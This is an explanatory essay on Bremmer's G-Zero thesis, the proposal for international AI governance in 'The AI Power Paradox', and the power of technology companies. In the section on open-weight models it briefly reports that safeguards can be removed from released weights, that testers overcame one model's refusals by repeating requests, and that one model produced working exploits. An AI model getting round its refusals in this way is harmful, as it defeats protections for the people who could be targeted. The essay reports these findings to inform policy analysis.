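# Ian Bremmer's G-Zero world and the leadership vacuum in AI governance

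## What is a G-Zero world, and why did Bremmer and Roubini say one had begun?

A G-Zero world is one in which no country or group of countries is both willing and able to drive a global agenda. The name plays on the G-7, a group of rich democracies, and the G-20, a wider group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, introduced the term in early 2011 to describe the world economy after the financial crisis. Bremmer has since applied it to war, trade and climate, and more recently to artificial intelligence, where companies are developing the technology faster than governments can agree on rules for it.

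### Global public goods and hegemons

The term builds on an older theory about who pays for international order. A global public good, such as financial stability or open sea lanes, benefits all countries whether or not they pay for it. Because nobody can exclude the countries that don't contribute, every government has some reason to let others carry the cost. If enough governments do this, nobody provides the good. A hegemon, meaning a state strong enough to set international rules and bear much of the cost of upholding them, can solve this problem because it gains enough from a stable system to pay for one even when others don't contribute. O'Brien (2003), in *The Governance of Globalization*, lists examples of what people credit to six decades of American hegemony, including free flows of trade, stable exchange rates and the containment of war.

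The economist Charles Kindleberger developed hegemonic stability theory from the experience of the 1930s. As Eichengreen (1996) recounts in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, Kindleberger traced the economic instability between the world wars to the absence of a dominant power "willing and able" to stabilize the system. Morrison, in *The London Monetary and Economic Conference of 1933*, quotes a blunter version, that in the 1920s "Britain could not, and the United States would not" act as world leader. Bremmer applies the same test, under which a state that lacks either the means or the will to lead leaves the same gap.

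### The argument of 2011

*Foreign Affairs* published Bremmer and Roubini's *A G-Zero World* (2011) at the end of January that year, a little over two years after the crash. The article sets out to explain why the G-20 worked so well at first and then so badly. The G-20's meetings in Washington in November 2008 and London in April 2009 produced joint monetary and fiscal expansion, more money for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and new rules for financial institutions. Bremmer and Roubini attributed this early cooperation to fear, because every member faced the same threat at the same time.

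Then the G-20's members recovered at different speeds. Chinese and Indian banks were less exposed to the losses of American and European banks, China's foreign reserves protected it from the panic, and the Chinese government could order infrastructure spending and create jobs quickly. In the rich countries, unemployment stayed high and voters threw governments out. Without a shared emergency, the members no longer wanted the same policies, and they used the G-20 to fight over currencies and trade.

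Could anyone else have taken over? Bremmer and Roubini went through the candidates:

- The United States lacked the resources to go on as the main provider of global public goods.
- Europe had the eurozone to save, and Japan had its own economic and political troubles, which also disposed of a "G-3" of the three rich powers.
- China had no interest in the burdens of leadership, so there would be no G-2, a joint leadership by Washington and Beijing.
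- Brazil and India, whose help any global solution would need, cared far more about development at home.

Bremmer and Roubini expected conflict to follow, most of it economic. They thought the most important source might be the argument over how to prevent another financial meltdown. Money moves across borders but regulators are national, so stability might eventually require a global super-regulator. Developing countries, however, feared that tighter common rules would bind them to the economies they blamed for the crash. Bremmer and Roubini also expected currency wars, rising protectionism that the World Trade Organization (WTO) could not manage, and fights over foreign takeovers, like the uproar in Washington when a Chinese state oil company bid for the American firm Unocal in 2005.

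The idea was popular at the World Economic Forum in Davos, though not with everyone. According to a Eurasia Group press release from February 2011, Nicolas Sarkozy, then about to lead the G-20, "was not amused", and Il SaKong, who had chaired South Korea's committee for the Seoul summit, complained that the authors offered no solution. Bremmer replied that G-Zero "isn't aspirational, it's analytic."

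### Winners, losers and what comes next

Bremmer turned the article into a book, *Every Nation for Itself*, and explained it in a talk of the same name at the Carnegie Council (2012). By then his list of reasons had grown. More countries were involved in negotiations, which makes any agreement slower. Japan and Europe had broadly shared American views when they rose after 1945, but China, which was poor per person, authoritarian and state-capitalist, did not. Bremmer also said Americans had become less willing to lead, asking, "Why would we fix Afghanistan when we can't fix New Orleans?"

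The winners in a G-Zero world are countries that can turn from one partner to another, which Bremmer calls pivot states. Turkey was the prime example. It had opened new embassies across Africa, and Iraq had replaced Italy as its second-largest trading partner. Canada could sell its oil to China if the United States declined a pipeline. Mexico could not pivot in the same way, because its trade, tourism and remittances all depended on the United States. It risked becoming what Bremmer calls a shadow state, a country tied to a single large one. The United States does fairly well, at least for a while, because frightened investors buy its debt. But this lets its politicians put off fixing the deficit, a trap Bremmer named the "safe-haven curse".

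His advice was to stop holding global summits and let smaller groups of like-minded countries do what they could. One example was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact, but the United States withdrew in 2017, so this approach too turned out to depend on American willingness to take part.

Bremmer did not think that G-Zero could last. He called it an interregnum, and said that what follows depends on whether the United States and China get along and on how much other countries matter. Crossing the two questions gives four outcomes:

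| | Other countries matter little | Other countries matter a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **US and China cooperate** | A G-2, in which the two lead together | A concert of powers, like a G-20 that works |
| **US and China are at odds** | Something like a second cold war | A world of regions |

In the Harper's interview *Every Nation for Itself*, Bremmer called the G-2 possible but unlikely, because China would have to rebalance its economy, the United States would have to hand over some power, and the two would still clash over market access, intellectual property, cybersecurity and defense. He thought a world of regions was more likely. Integration in Europe would be largely voluntary and run through institutions, while Russia would impose it on its neighbors through energy and security. Asian countries would lean toward China for trade and toward the United States for protection, for as long as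 they could manage both.

### Two great powers and no leader

"G-Zero" describes a lack of global leadership, which depends on what the great powers do. People often mistake it for a claim about polarity, which is the number of great powers as judged by their capabilities.

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, thinks the world has two dominant powers, the United States and China. In *It Is a Bipolar World Whether Folks Like It or Not*, he reviewed seven measures that Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper of the Stimson Center had used to argue for a lopsided multipolarity. He excluded three as outliers, including an index that shows China overtaking the United States in power in 1990. The other four (national income counted two ways, total national wealth, and an index of power in Asia) put the two countries far above all others.

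Bremmer can accept nearly all of this. His January 2025 column, *What happens when no one's in charge*, described the same two countries as the most powerful "by a wide margin" and complained that both reject responsibility for the rest of the planet. He does disagree about economics. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026* (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2026) describes an "increasingly multipolar" economic order, alongside a security order that the United States dominates and a digital order in which technology companies rival states. But the G-Zero argument doesn't depend on a multipolar economy. Drezner also gives it some support when he remarks that talk of multipolarity suits China, which can then keep a low profile and avoid responsibilities it doesn't want.

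### Drezner's stronger objection

The more damaging criticism came from Drezner (2012), who argued in *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* that international economic governance had done its job after 2008. The argument became a journal article, *The System Worked* (2013), and then Drezner's 2014 book of the same title. The article's abstract mentions the "G-Zero" verdict as part of the pessimism it disputes.

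He compared the 2008 crisis with the Great Depression. World trade and industrial output at first fell faster after 2008 than after 1929. But four years later, industrial output was 10 percent above its starting level, whereas at the same point in the Depression it had been a third below. Trade was up by more than 5 percent, compared with a 25 percent fall in the Depression.

Drezner then applied Kindleberger's list of what a stabilizer must do in a crash: keep markets open to goods that sellers urgently need to sell, keep up long-term lending when private lenders retreat, and supply emergency cash to the financial system. New protectionist measures affected less than 0.8 percent of world trade in the first year after the peak of the crisis. The central banks of the G-7 and Switzerland agreed on unlimited currency swaps, in which they lend one another their own currencies. The G-20 agreed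 to triple the IMF's reserves to $750 billion. Some of the fights that Bremmer and Roubini had predicted also went better than they expected. Governments negotiated the Basel III rules on bank capital in two years, compared with more than six for the previous version, and China let its currency rise by about 5 percent a year after pressure through the G-20.

A reviewer of Drezner's book in Boston Review agreed that the world had escaped a second Depression, but objected that Drezner counts anything short of utter collapse as success and credits the wrong actors. The reviewer argued that individual states prevented one through improvised measures, above all the US Federal Reserve's lending to foreign central banks and the American bank bailout, while the G-20 mostly had its members promise what they already meant to do.

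The two agree more than they seem to, because Drezner also gives American leadership much of the credit. If they are right about that, Bremmer and Roubini were too quick to say that the United States lacked the resources. Their broader worry holds up better, because a system saved by one country's decisions is in trouble if that country decides differently next time. Trade fits their argument less well. The American share of world imports had dropped from 18.1 to 12.3 percent in a decade and Washington was doing little on trade policy, yet markets stayed open. Drezner attributes this partly to the WTO and other institutions that already favored openness. So public goods can outlast active leadership, at least for some years and where the institutions already exist. Drezner notes that such institutions can uphold old norms more easily than they can devise new ones.

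### How the claim changed

In 2011 Bremmer and Roubini argued that the United States lacked the means to lead. In the later Harper's interview, Bremmer called it both "unwilling and unable", though he insisted that it was still the only superpower. In the January 2025 column, he described it as the only nation powerful enough to lead, and in many ways stronger than ever relative to its rivals and allies, but no longer willing to do so. The text for an episode of his GZERO World podcast about a speech he gave in 2025 reads, "It's walking away by choice." When Eurasia Group (2026) announced its 2026 report, it quoted him saying that the United States "is itself unwinding its own global order."

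Bremmer and Roubini ruled out China as a global leader because it did not want to lead. In 2025 Bremmer wrote that it "couldn't lead even if it wanted to", because it lacked legitimacy and had economic troubles at home. The explanation for the United States has moved roughly the opposite way, from inability to unwillingness, but the conclusion that neither country will lead has stayed the same.

A charitable reading is that the facts changed. Donald Trump's return to office was a major change, and the Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global Risks* says the new US National Security Strategy made the retreat from primacy official. But Bremmer treats Trump as a symptom. In his 2025 account, the shift began earlier, as the West failed to integrate Russia, China grew rich without liberalizing, and tens of millions of voters in rich democracies decided that globalism did nothing for them.

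The shifting start date is harder to excuse. Bremmer and Roubini wrote in 2011 that "we are now living in a G-Zero world", and Bremmer said in 2012 that the 2008 crisis had brought it on. Bremmer (2017) then wrote in *G-Zero Era* that the era was "now upon us". Eurasia Group (2025) said that the world had lived this way for "nearly a decade", which implies a start in about 2015 or 2016, but the same press release quoted Bremmer saying that G-Zero had "officially arrived". Some imprecision is fair because the erosion was slow. But if we can't tell whether the condition held in 2013, for example, we can't identify its effects by comparing the years before and after it began.

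### What would count against it

Bremmer claims that nobody leads, and that conflicts multiply and global problems go unsolved as a result. Different evidence bears on each claim.

The diagnosis would be wrong if some country or group took on a real burden to address a global problem, others followed, and the arrangement outlasted the emergency. It would have to last because Bremmer and Roubini allowed from the start for cooperation in a panic. Bremmer and Kupchan have since made a bolder forecast, that in the next global crisis there will be no "committee to save the world". A coordinated rescue on the scale of 2008 would refute that forecast, but American activity alone would not. They cite record defense spending, strikes on Iran and the largest arms package ever for Taiwan as signs that the United States still has global reach, but they see it using that reach more unilaterally and less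 reliably. Since past hegemons also served themselves, the thesis depends on a judgment about how self-interested a country can be and still count as a leader.

The predicted consequences of a G-Zero world have a mixed record. The surge of protectionism expected in 2011 had not come by 2012. It came later, with average US tariffs by 2026 at levels last seen in the 1930s, but more because Washington changed its policy than because G-20 members quarreled. Even so, Bremmer and Kupchan list deglobalization among their "red herrings" for 2026, because other governments keep signing trade deals with one another. They also expect the truce between the United States and China to hold for the year. In GZERO Media's *Three reasons for optimism in a leaderless world*, Bremmer goes further and argues that American strength in AI and Chinese strength in clean energy balance each other and so steady globalization.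 The evidence on war seems to support him better. Drezner found the world about as peaceful in 2012 as in 2007, whereas Bremmer and Kupchan count some 60 active conflicts, the most since the Second World War, though the count alone doesn't show whether a lack of leadership caused them.

Bremmer's firm grades its own forecasts. GZERO Media's *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025) scored "G-zero wins" as a good call. Its misses were more specific predictions: no ceasefire came in Ukraine, and the break between the United States and China was much shorter than forecast. The G-Zero claim is general and hard to get wrong, because it is confirmed if every candidate for leadership lacks either the will or the means to lead, and in most years a critic of any government can find one of the two lacking. The claim is easier to test one field at a time. In 2008, for example, the United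 States led in finance but did little in trade, a difference that a single verdict on "the world" would have hidden.

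## What did Bremmer and Suleyman propose in "The AI Power Paradox"?

In August 2023, Bremmer published "The AI Power Paradox" in *Foreign Affairs* with Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection AI. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued that the paradox is that AI creates problems for policymakers and, because it evolves so fast, also makes those problems progressively harder to solve.

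Bremmer has explained the title in other ways. In PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), he said it referred to the biggest geopolitical change of his lifetime happening outside governments. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a one-page summary, describes AI as too powerful to govern easily and too beneficial to ban. The essay's own explanation is the most useful of the three because it predicts that governments that wait will face a harder job.

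### Why AI would get harder to govern

Bremmer and Suleyman start with the speed of AI development. The computing power used to train the most powerful models had grown about tenfold a year for ten years. *The AI Power Paradox* puts the total increase at five billion-fold, compared with 32-fold under Moore's Law, by which computing power doubles every two years. Meanwhile, the European Union had taken a decade or more to regulate older digital technologies, and its AI Act, still a draft, would not apply in full before 2026.

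Copying a model costs almost nothing. Meta's Llama-1 leaked online within days of its debut in March 2023. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth its size. A rule adopted late therefore has to deal with the copies already in circulation.

AI is also dual use, meaning that the same system can have civilian and military applications. A system that diagnoses diseases might be able to create a new disease, so governments can't ban the dangerous systems and keep the rest. Outside China, a handful of private companies decide what the models can do and who may use them, and these companies understand the models better than any regulator does.

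The last reason is the contest between the United States and China. Both governments treat AI as zero-sum, and each fears the other's lead more than it fears the technology, so a pause looks to them like unilateral disarmament.

These reasons don't all support the paradox equally. Dual use and great-power rivalry make AI hard to govern at any time, but they don't obviously get worse each year. Speed and copying make it harder to govern with each year of delay, because the systems become more capable and more people have them. The effect of private control is less certain, because Bremmer and Suleyman allow that the few leading firms might keep their advantage or lose it to many smaller ones, which would be harder to regulate.

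### Technoprudentialism and the five principles

Their answer is "technoprudentialism". The word comes from macroprudential policy, in which financial authorities watch for threats to the whole financial system as well as to individual banks. A technoprudential regime would look for threats to global stability from AI and reduce them without choking off innovation. Bremmer and Suleyman set out five principles for it:

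- Precautionary: regulators should prevent the worst harms before they happen, since some could be irreversible. Developers and owners should carry the burden of proving that a system is safe above some reasonable threshold.
- Agile: the rules should change as the technology does.
- Inclusive: AI companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements. Scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups should have seats too.
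- Impermeable: the rules should cover every country and the whole supply chain, from chips to end users. Joining should be easy and leaving should be costly.
- Targeted: regulators should match the tool to the risk, using voluntary guidance for some and strict enforcement for others. For this they need direct access to the most important models.

It is difficult to have all of these at once. Impermeability conflicts with agility because an agreement that binds every country and every large company takes a long time to negotiate and, if each signatory has to approve changes, a long time to amend. Bremmer and Suleyman don't say which should take priority.

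In December 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman published a shorter version of "The AI Power Paradox", titled *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, in the IMF's magazine *F&D*. It restates the paradox and the five principles but leaves out the institutions that would apply them, which are the more contentious part of the plan.

### Three regimes and their powers

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted at least three overlapping regimes, each modeled on an existing arrangement.

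| Regime | Model | Task | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assess the state of AI, its risks and possible policies | Advice only |
| US–China arms control | Cold War arms control | Prevent an arms race and slow the spread of dangerous systems | Monitoring and verification of chips and data centers, with guardrails that a third party polices |
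| Geotechnology Stability Board | Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Prevent AI crises or respond to them | Taking down dangerous models or directing national authorities to do so |

Accounts differ on how strong the panel would be. The IPCC reviews existing research and reports to governments, but in the PBS interview Suleyman described something closer to an inspectorate, with access to all the largest commercial and academic labs. It would test their models, look at their training data, and tell competitors about any weaknesses it found so that they could fix their own systems.

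Two months later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) proposed a milder body in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, a panel that would not acquire regulatory or policymaking authority. This larger group included Bremmer, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The panel would start as "a purely fact-finding exercise", protect companies' intellectual property, and leave direct research to a network of safety institutes. Governments and companies would find it easier to join such a panel, but they could also ignore it more easily.

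The second regime resembles arms control, although Bremmer and Suleyman reject nuclear arms control as a template for AI as a whole because AI models are too easy to copy and private companies own them. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes many advanced chips, but running it takes far fewer. Controls on chips and data centers could therefore limit who builds such a model, even though they do little once it has spread. Bremmer and Suleyman don't specify a ceiling on computing power, name the third party or say what would happen to a country that cheated.

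The United States was already using export controls on chips against China. At a panel that autumn in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, Suleyman called chips a choke point and "a great lever" for bringing China to the table. He also called the controls a declaration of economic war, and Bremmer said they had made the Chinese more convinced that the United States meant to contain them. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worried that the controls gave every other country a reason to remove American technology from its supply chains. If that happened, the choke point would weaken before anyone had agreed on how to use it jointly.

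The Geotechnology Stability Board would have more power than the Financial Stability Board (FSB), on which it is modeled. The FSB brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators to spot weaknesses and coordinate responses, but it can't legally compel its members to do anything. The Geotechnology Stability Board could order the removal of a dangerous AI model that someone had uploaded. That could get the model taken off a website, but it wouldn't stop people who had already downloaded it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, other people can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody can monitor them. A power to inspect models before release would be more useful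 than a power to take them down, and it would fit the precautionary principle better.

### The weakest link

Bremmer and Suleyman base the principle of impermeability on their view that AI safety is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. In the IMF version, "just one defection" could let a dangerous model escape. Climate change is different because the sum of everyone's efforts is what matters, so a country that does nothing makes the total a little worse.

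Suppose ten countries each get a safety score out of 10. Nine score 9 and one scores 1, so the average is (9 × 9 + 1) / 10 = 8.2. But if a dangerous model can escape from any of the ten, everyone's protection equals the lowest score, which is 1. If the nine careful countries all improve to 10, the average rises to 9.1 and the protection is still 1. If they keep their own rules unchanged and help the careless country improve from 1 to 5, the average rises only to 8.6, but the protection rises to 5.

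So careful countries should focus on the laggard. The laggard can also demand large concessions in return for cooperating, which is one reason to make entry easy and exit hard. This is also why the small groups of like-minded countries that Bremmer recommended in 2012 would not be enough for AI. Members of such a group can benefit from trading with each other, but they would still be exposed to a model that someone outside the group releases.

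The calculation assumes, though, that the country scoring 1 is able to cause the harm. Suppose only three of the ten can build a frontier model, all three score 9, and nobody else can get hold of one. Then the protection is 9, and the careless country's rules hardly matter. The minimum should cover only those who have a dangerous model or can obtain one, and few countries can build one at the frontier. Bremmer and Suleyman say that most countries lack the money and know-how to compete. In May 2026, models from the American companies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had the highest scores in data from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The best Chinese model was about eight points below the top on Epoch's index, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

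### How quickly does the list grow?

Powerful models spread beyond their developers mainly through open-weight releases, which let anyone download the weights and run or modify the model. Bremmer and Suleyman, who used the term "open source", forecast that future models would probably become available this way "just two or three years" after the leading labs developed them. This was a reasonable guess at the time. Toner similarly put open models two to four years behind the best closed ones when she spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations.

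The actual lag is now much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model on an index of capabilities. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The forecast lag was about eight to twelve times as long as Kimi's.

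Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months under a stricter test of what counts as catching up. In cyber skills, AISI measured four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks, gave the largest estimate, eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Open models tend to do worse on such tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading labs also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the true gap may be larger than any of these figures. But even ten months is less than half of Bremmer and Suleyman's lower figure of two years.

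A lag also doesn't measure how dangerous the older model is. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. Yet its successor, GLM-5.3, could already do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it turned Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. If an ability is enough to cause a disaster, what matters is when the first open model acquires it, however far the frontier has advanced by then.

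Governance probably doesn't have to be watertight everywhere at the stage of building and releasing models. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, decide whether to train a frontier model and whether to publish its weights. If all of them held back dangerous weights and guarded them against theft, most other countries could have weak rules without putting everyone at risk. But an agreement to do this would have to include the companies that publish weights, and it would have to be very strict, because a single release would expose everyone. After a release, watertight governance is impossible, because no government can police every computer. The remaining protection is defense. AISI treats the lag before everyone has similar tools as time for people with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses.

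So the "watertight everywhere" standard is stricter than necessary before a model is released and impossible to meet afterwards. It would be more reasonable if training became so cheap that dozens of countries could build dangerous models from scratch. Bremmer and Suleyman expected costs to fall this way, which is the best argument for starting with broad membership.

Their more specific idea for open models has held up poorly. They hoped that Washington and Beijing would jointly build safety limits into open-source software, for example to stop models from explaining how to make biological weapons. AISI reports that anyone with the weights can often easily undo training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In its tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The regulatory gap that worried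 Bremmer and Suleyman also remained three years later. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk did not yet cover open models.

### Did they overlook earlier work?

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said from the audience that he was disappointed the essay gave so little credit to existing work on AI governance, which he said had gone on for almost a decade at the G-7, the G-20 and the OECD. He had already sent a response to *Foreign Affairs*, which published it as "An AI Oversight". Suleyman apologized and joked that Bremmer was terrible at research.

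Bremmer's serious answer was that officials had been working on AI, but their leaders had not made it a priority. In his decades of talking to heads of government, the subject had almost never come up, and now it came up in every conversation. This is a fair point about political attention, but it doesn't answer Rotenberg. Bremmer and Suleyman had written that AI governance meant "starting from scratch", and that claim depends on how much already existed. Suleyman softened the claim at the same event. He said that existing regulators could make a lot of progress, and strongly agreed when Toner said that one bill or agency could never handle every AI problem. Even so, the IMF version that December again described governments as waking up to the challenge in 2023.

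### An AI executive asking for a seat

Suleyman was running an AI company while arguing that AI companies should help write the rules. "The AI Power Paradox" discloses his position and anticipates concern about a conflict of interest. Under its proposal, companies would not have the same rights as states, states would keep a final veto over policy, and governments would have to guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators.

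The veto is a safeguard, but Bremmer and Suleyman also say that governments neither understand nor control AI. A government that depends on companies to tell it what is dangerous may not know when to use its veto. The proposed audits of important models would help if the auditors had enough expertise of their own. Bremmer and Suleyman warn against capture but offer no other way to prevent it.

The comparison with finance doesn't support making companies signatories either. Bremmer and Suleyman describe the FSB as a body of public authorities that try to contain risks from banks and other institutions. Authorities can consult and inspect companies without making them parties to an agreement. Bremmer seemed unsure about this part of the proposal. The essay calls for companies to be signatories, but when he described governments and companies working together on PBS, he said, "I don't know if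 that means as treaty signatories." At the Council on Foreign Relations, he was "not super comfortable" with such hybrid governance but defended it on grounds of urgency, saying he would think differently with ten years to get it right and a more stable US government. One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox*, a response to the essay, puts more weight on the role of governments, arguing that they will need the ability to halt and steer AI development and that private firms must not set its course alone.

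### Cooperation in a world without leaders

The plan needs the United States and China to agree on limits, a third party to police them, and nearly everyone else to join. A G-Zero world has nobody to organize this. According to the Eurasia Group summary, technoprudential governance would essentially sit "above" geopolitics, as financial governance supposedly does. But by Bremmer and Roubini's account, financial cooperation did not outlast the panic that produced it.

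Bremmer and Suleyman reply that the United States and China share an interest in keeping systems that threaten the authority of states away from criminals and terrorists. On PBS, Bremmer added that China has as much invested in the existing order as the United States does, and that the Americans and Soviets managed to limit nuclear weapons though they had far less in common.

A shared interest in the outcome isn't enough, however. Two rivals may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet each may still race for fear of being the only one to hold back. The second regime rightly addresses this problem through monitoring and verification, but the rivals have to trust each other enough to let inspectors in. Bremmer and Suleyman also say that a strong regime would ease tensions between the two countries, and perhaps it would, but those same tensions make it hard to create one.

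Other scholars saw similar obstacles but drew more modest conclusions. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) thought a promising foundation of international regimes was emerging, but that competition between states and dysfunctional institutions were holding it back. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that many people expected overlapping institutions for particular uses and effects of AI. The three regimes could fit into such a patchwork, though Bremmer and Suleyman had said a patchwork would be inadequate.

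Bremmer told PBS that domestic pressures in both countries worked against cooperation, and that it would probably take "a few slaps in the face", meaning crises, before they worked together. He and Suleyman wanted leaders to think about the institutions before those crises came. Expecting cooperation only after a crisis is consistent with the G-Zero thesis, but it fits less well with the paradox, because if the crisis involves an open-weight model, copies will already be circulating when the governments begin talks.

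## Do technology companies now hold the power of states?

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted AI companies at international summits because they thought these companies already made decisions that governments used to make. Bremmer had argued this in "The Technopolar Moment", an October 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He called the emerging order technopolar, rather than bipolar or multipolar, because a handful of large technology companies rivaled states for geopolitical influence.

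### Sovereignty over digital space

Bremmer's central claim was that technology companies are sovereign in the digital world. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021), a video about the essay, he said they build this world from the ground up, run its algorithms, own its data and make its rules. Oil companies and banks also had influence, but they operated in territory where governments could regulate them. Democracy Digest's *A 'Technopolar Moment'*, which quotes the essay, adds that technology companies, unlike oil companies and banks, increasingly supply the full range of products a modern society needs to run. In China, Alibaba and Tencent do this with payments, social media, streaming and logistics.

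Bremmer's main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Facebook and Twitter banned President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network the rioters had used. No government told them to. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer wrote that Congress and the judiciary were "powerless to respond". This is an overstatement, since the House of Representatives impeached Trump a week after the attack, though the Senate acquitted him. The bans also did not keep him from winning the presidency again.

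Bremmer sorted the companies into three kinds by their attitude to governments, and sketched what would follow if each kind prevailed.

| Kind of company | What it wants | Bremmer's examples in 2021 | If this kind prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globalists | To do business everywhere and be left alone | Apple, Tencent | No technology cold war, and more influence for Europe as a maker of rules |
| National champions | To work closely with the home government | Microsoft, Huawei, to a degree Amazon | A technology cold war in which other countries must align with the US or China |
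| Techno-utopians | To outgrow the state and take over its tasks | Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum, some projects of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg | Weaker governments and central banks, and more inequality |

Bremmer's categories are loose. By 2025 he was listing Tesla as a globalist company while calling Musk, who runs it, a former techno-utopian. He conceded from the start that servers, data centers and employees are all on some state's territory, so states "do have levers" if they are willing to use them.

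Bremmer and Roubini argued that in a G-Zero world no state would lead, but they left open what happens to the decisions that states fail to make. GZERO Media's *The next great game* counts technology companies among the new players stepping into the "power vacuum". Making such decisions isn't the same as leading, though, because a company can affect a war or an election without taking responsibility for solving the problem behind it.

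### Starlink in Ukraine

Bremmer's best-known example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. As he tells it in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), SpaceX sent thousands of terminals to Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022 and provided the service for free, which kept the country online. Months later, Ukraine asked for coverage of Russian-occupied Crimea so that it could attack Russian naval vessels with sea drones. Musk, whom Bremmer calls an "unelected, unaccountable private citizen," feared escalation and refused, which stopped the operation. Bremmer says even the Pentagon couldn't change his mind.

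Bremmer describes the refusal more accurately than many others do. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage, so that the Ukrainian drones lost their signal and washed ashore. Musk denied it. As Hetzner (2023) recounts in *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct*, Isaacson then withdrew the claim and said that the policy was older than the attack, but the Ukrainians hadn't known about it. According to the Washington Post's correction, reproduced in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, still repeats the withdrawn version as a reported event in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* (2026).

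The correction weakens the example but doesn't invalidate it. Refusing to extend a service is a smaller power than cutting it off in the middle of a battle, and most suppliers have it. Yet Snopes (2023) saw Musk's denial as, in effect, an admission that he had chosen to prevent the attack. The Kyiv Independent reported Musk saying that US sanctions barred him from switching on coverage in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential directive. If so, the state mattered more than the example suggests, because President Biden could have overruled Musk and didn't. This is Musk's own account, given a year after the event. It doesn't rule out the Pentagon pleas that Bremmer describes, but those pleas were not orders.

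A better example for Bremmer's argument emerged two months after his 2025 essay. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in an investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025), that Musk ordered a real shutoff in late September 2022 around Kherson and in other areas Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Soldiers lost contact, surveillance drones went dark, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in Beryslav failed, although Ukraine later recaptured the town. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

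Washington responded as a customer, with the Pentagon signing a contract in mid-2023 to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. After the Crimea story broke, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall asked whether future contracts should explicitly allow the military to use a product in war (Fortune, 2023). Contracts are a normal way for a state to control a supplier, but they haven't ended Musk's discretion. According to Babel's summary of an article in The Atlantic, Ukrainian officials appealed directly to Musk after a Russian drone flew into Kyiv's government district in January 2026. SpaceX then built a "whitelist" of Ukrainian users and blocked Russian ones.

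That July, President Zelenskyy asked Trump to help him get Musk's permission to use Starlink to guide strikes inside Russia. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that Trump didn't commit. Zelenskyy evidently thought Trump could influence Musk, but the decision was still Musk's to make.

### The case for the state

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, answered the 2021 essay within weeks. In his article, extracted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he points out that the number of states has grown steadily since 1945, because national groups want the security and autonomy that only self-government gives them. In an emergency, people turn to their government, not to Apple's chief executive. Governments also give companies their privileges, including limited liability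 and Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. And only states can legitimately use force. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly couldn't get chips because a government had blocked the sales.

Walt sums up his case by asking, in a line Bradford quotes, whether Facebook or France will still be here in a hundred years. France is the safer bet, but this doesn't settle who has influence now, since a company that will be gone in 2100 can still affect a battle in 2022. Walt's argument about privileges is more persuasive, because a government can take back what it has granted. The Week similarly noted that governments can break up technology companies, while so far no company has been able to break up a government.

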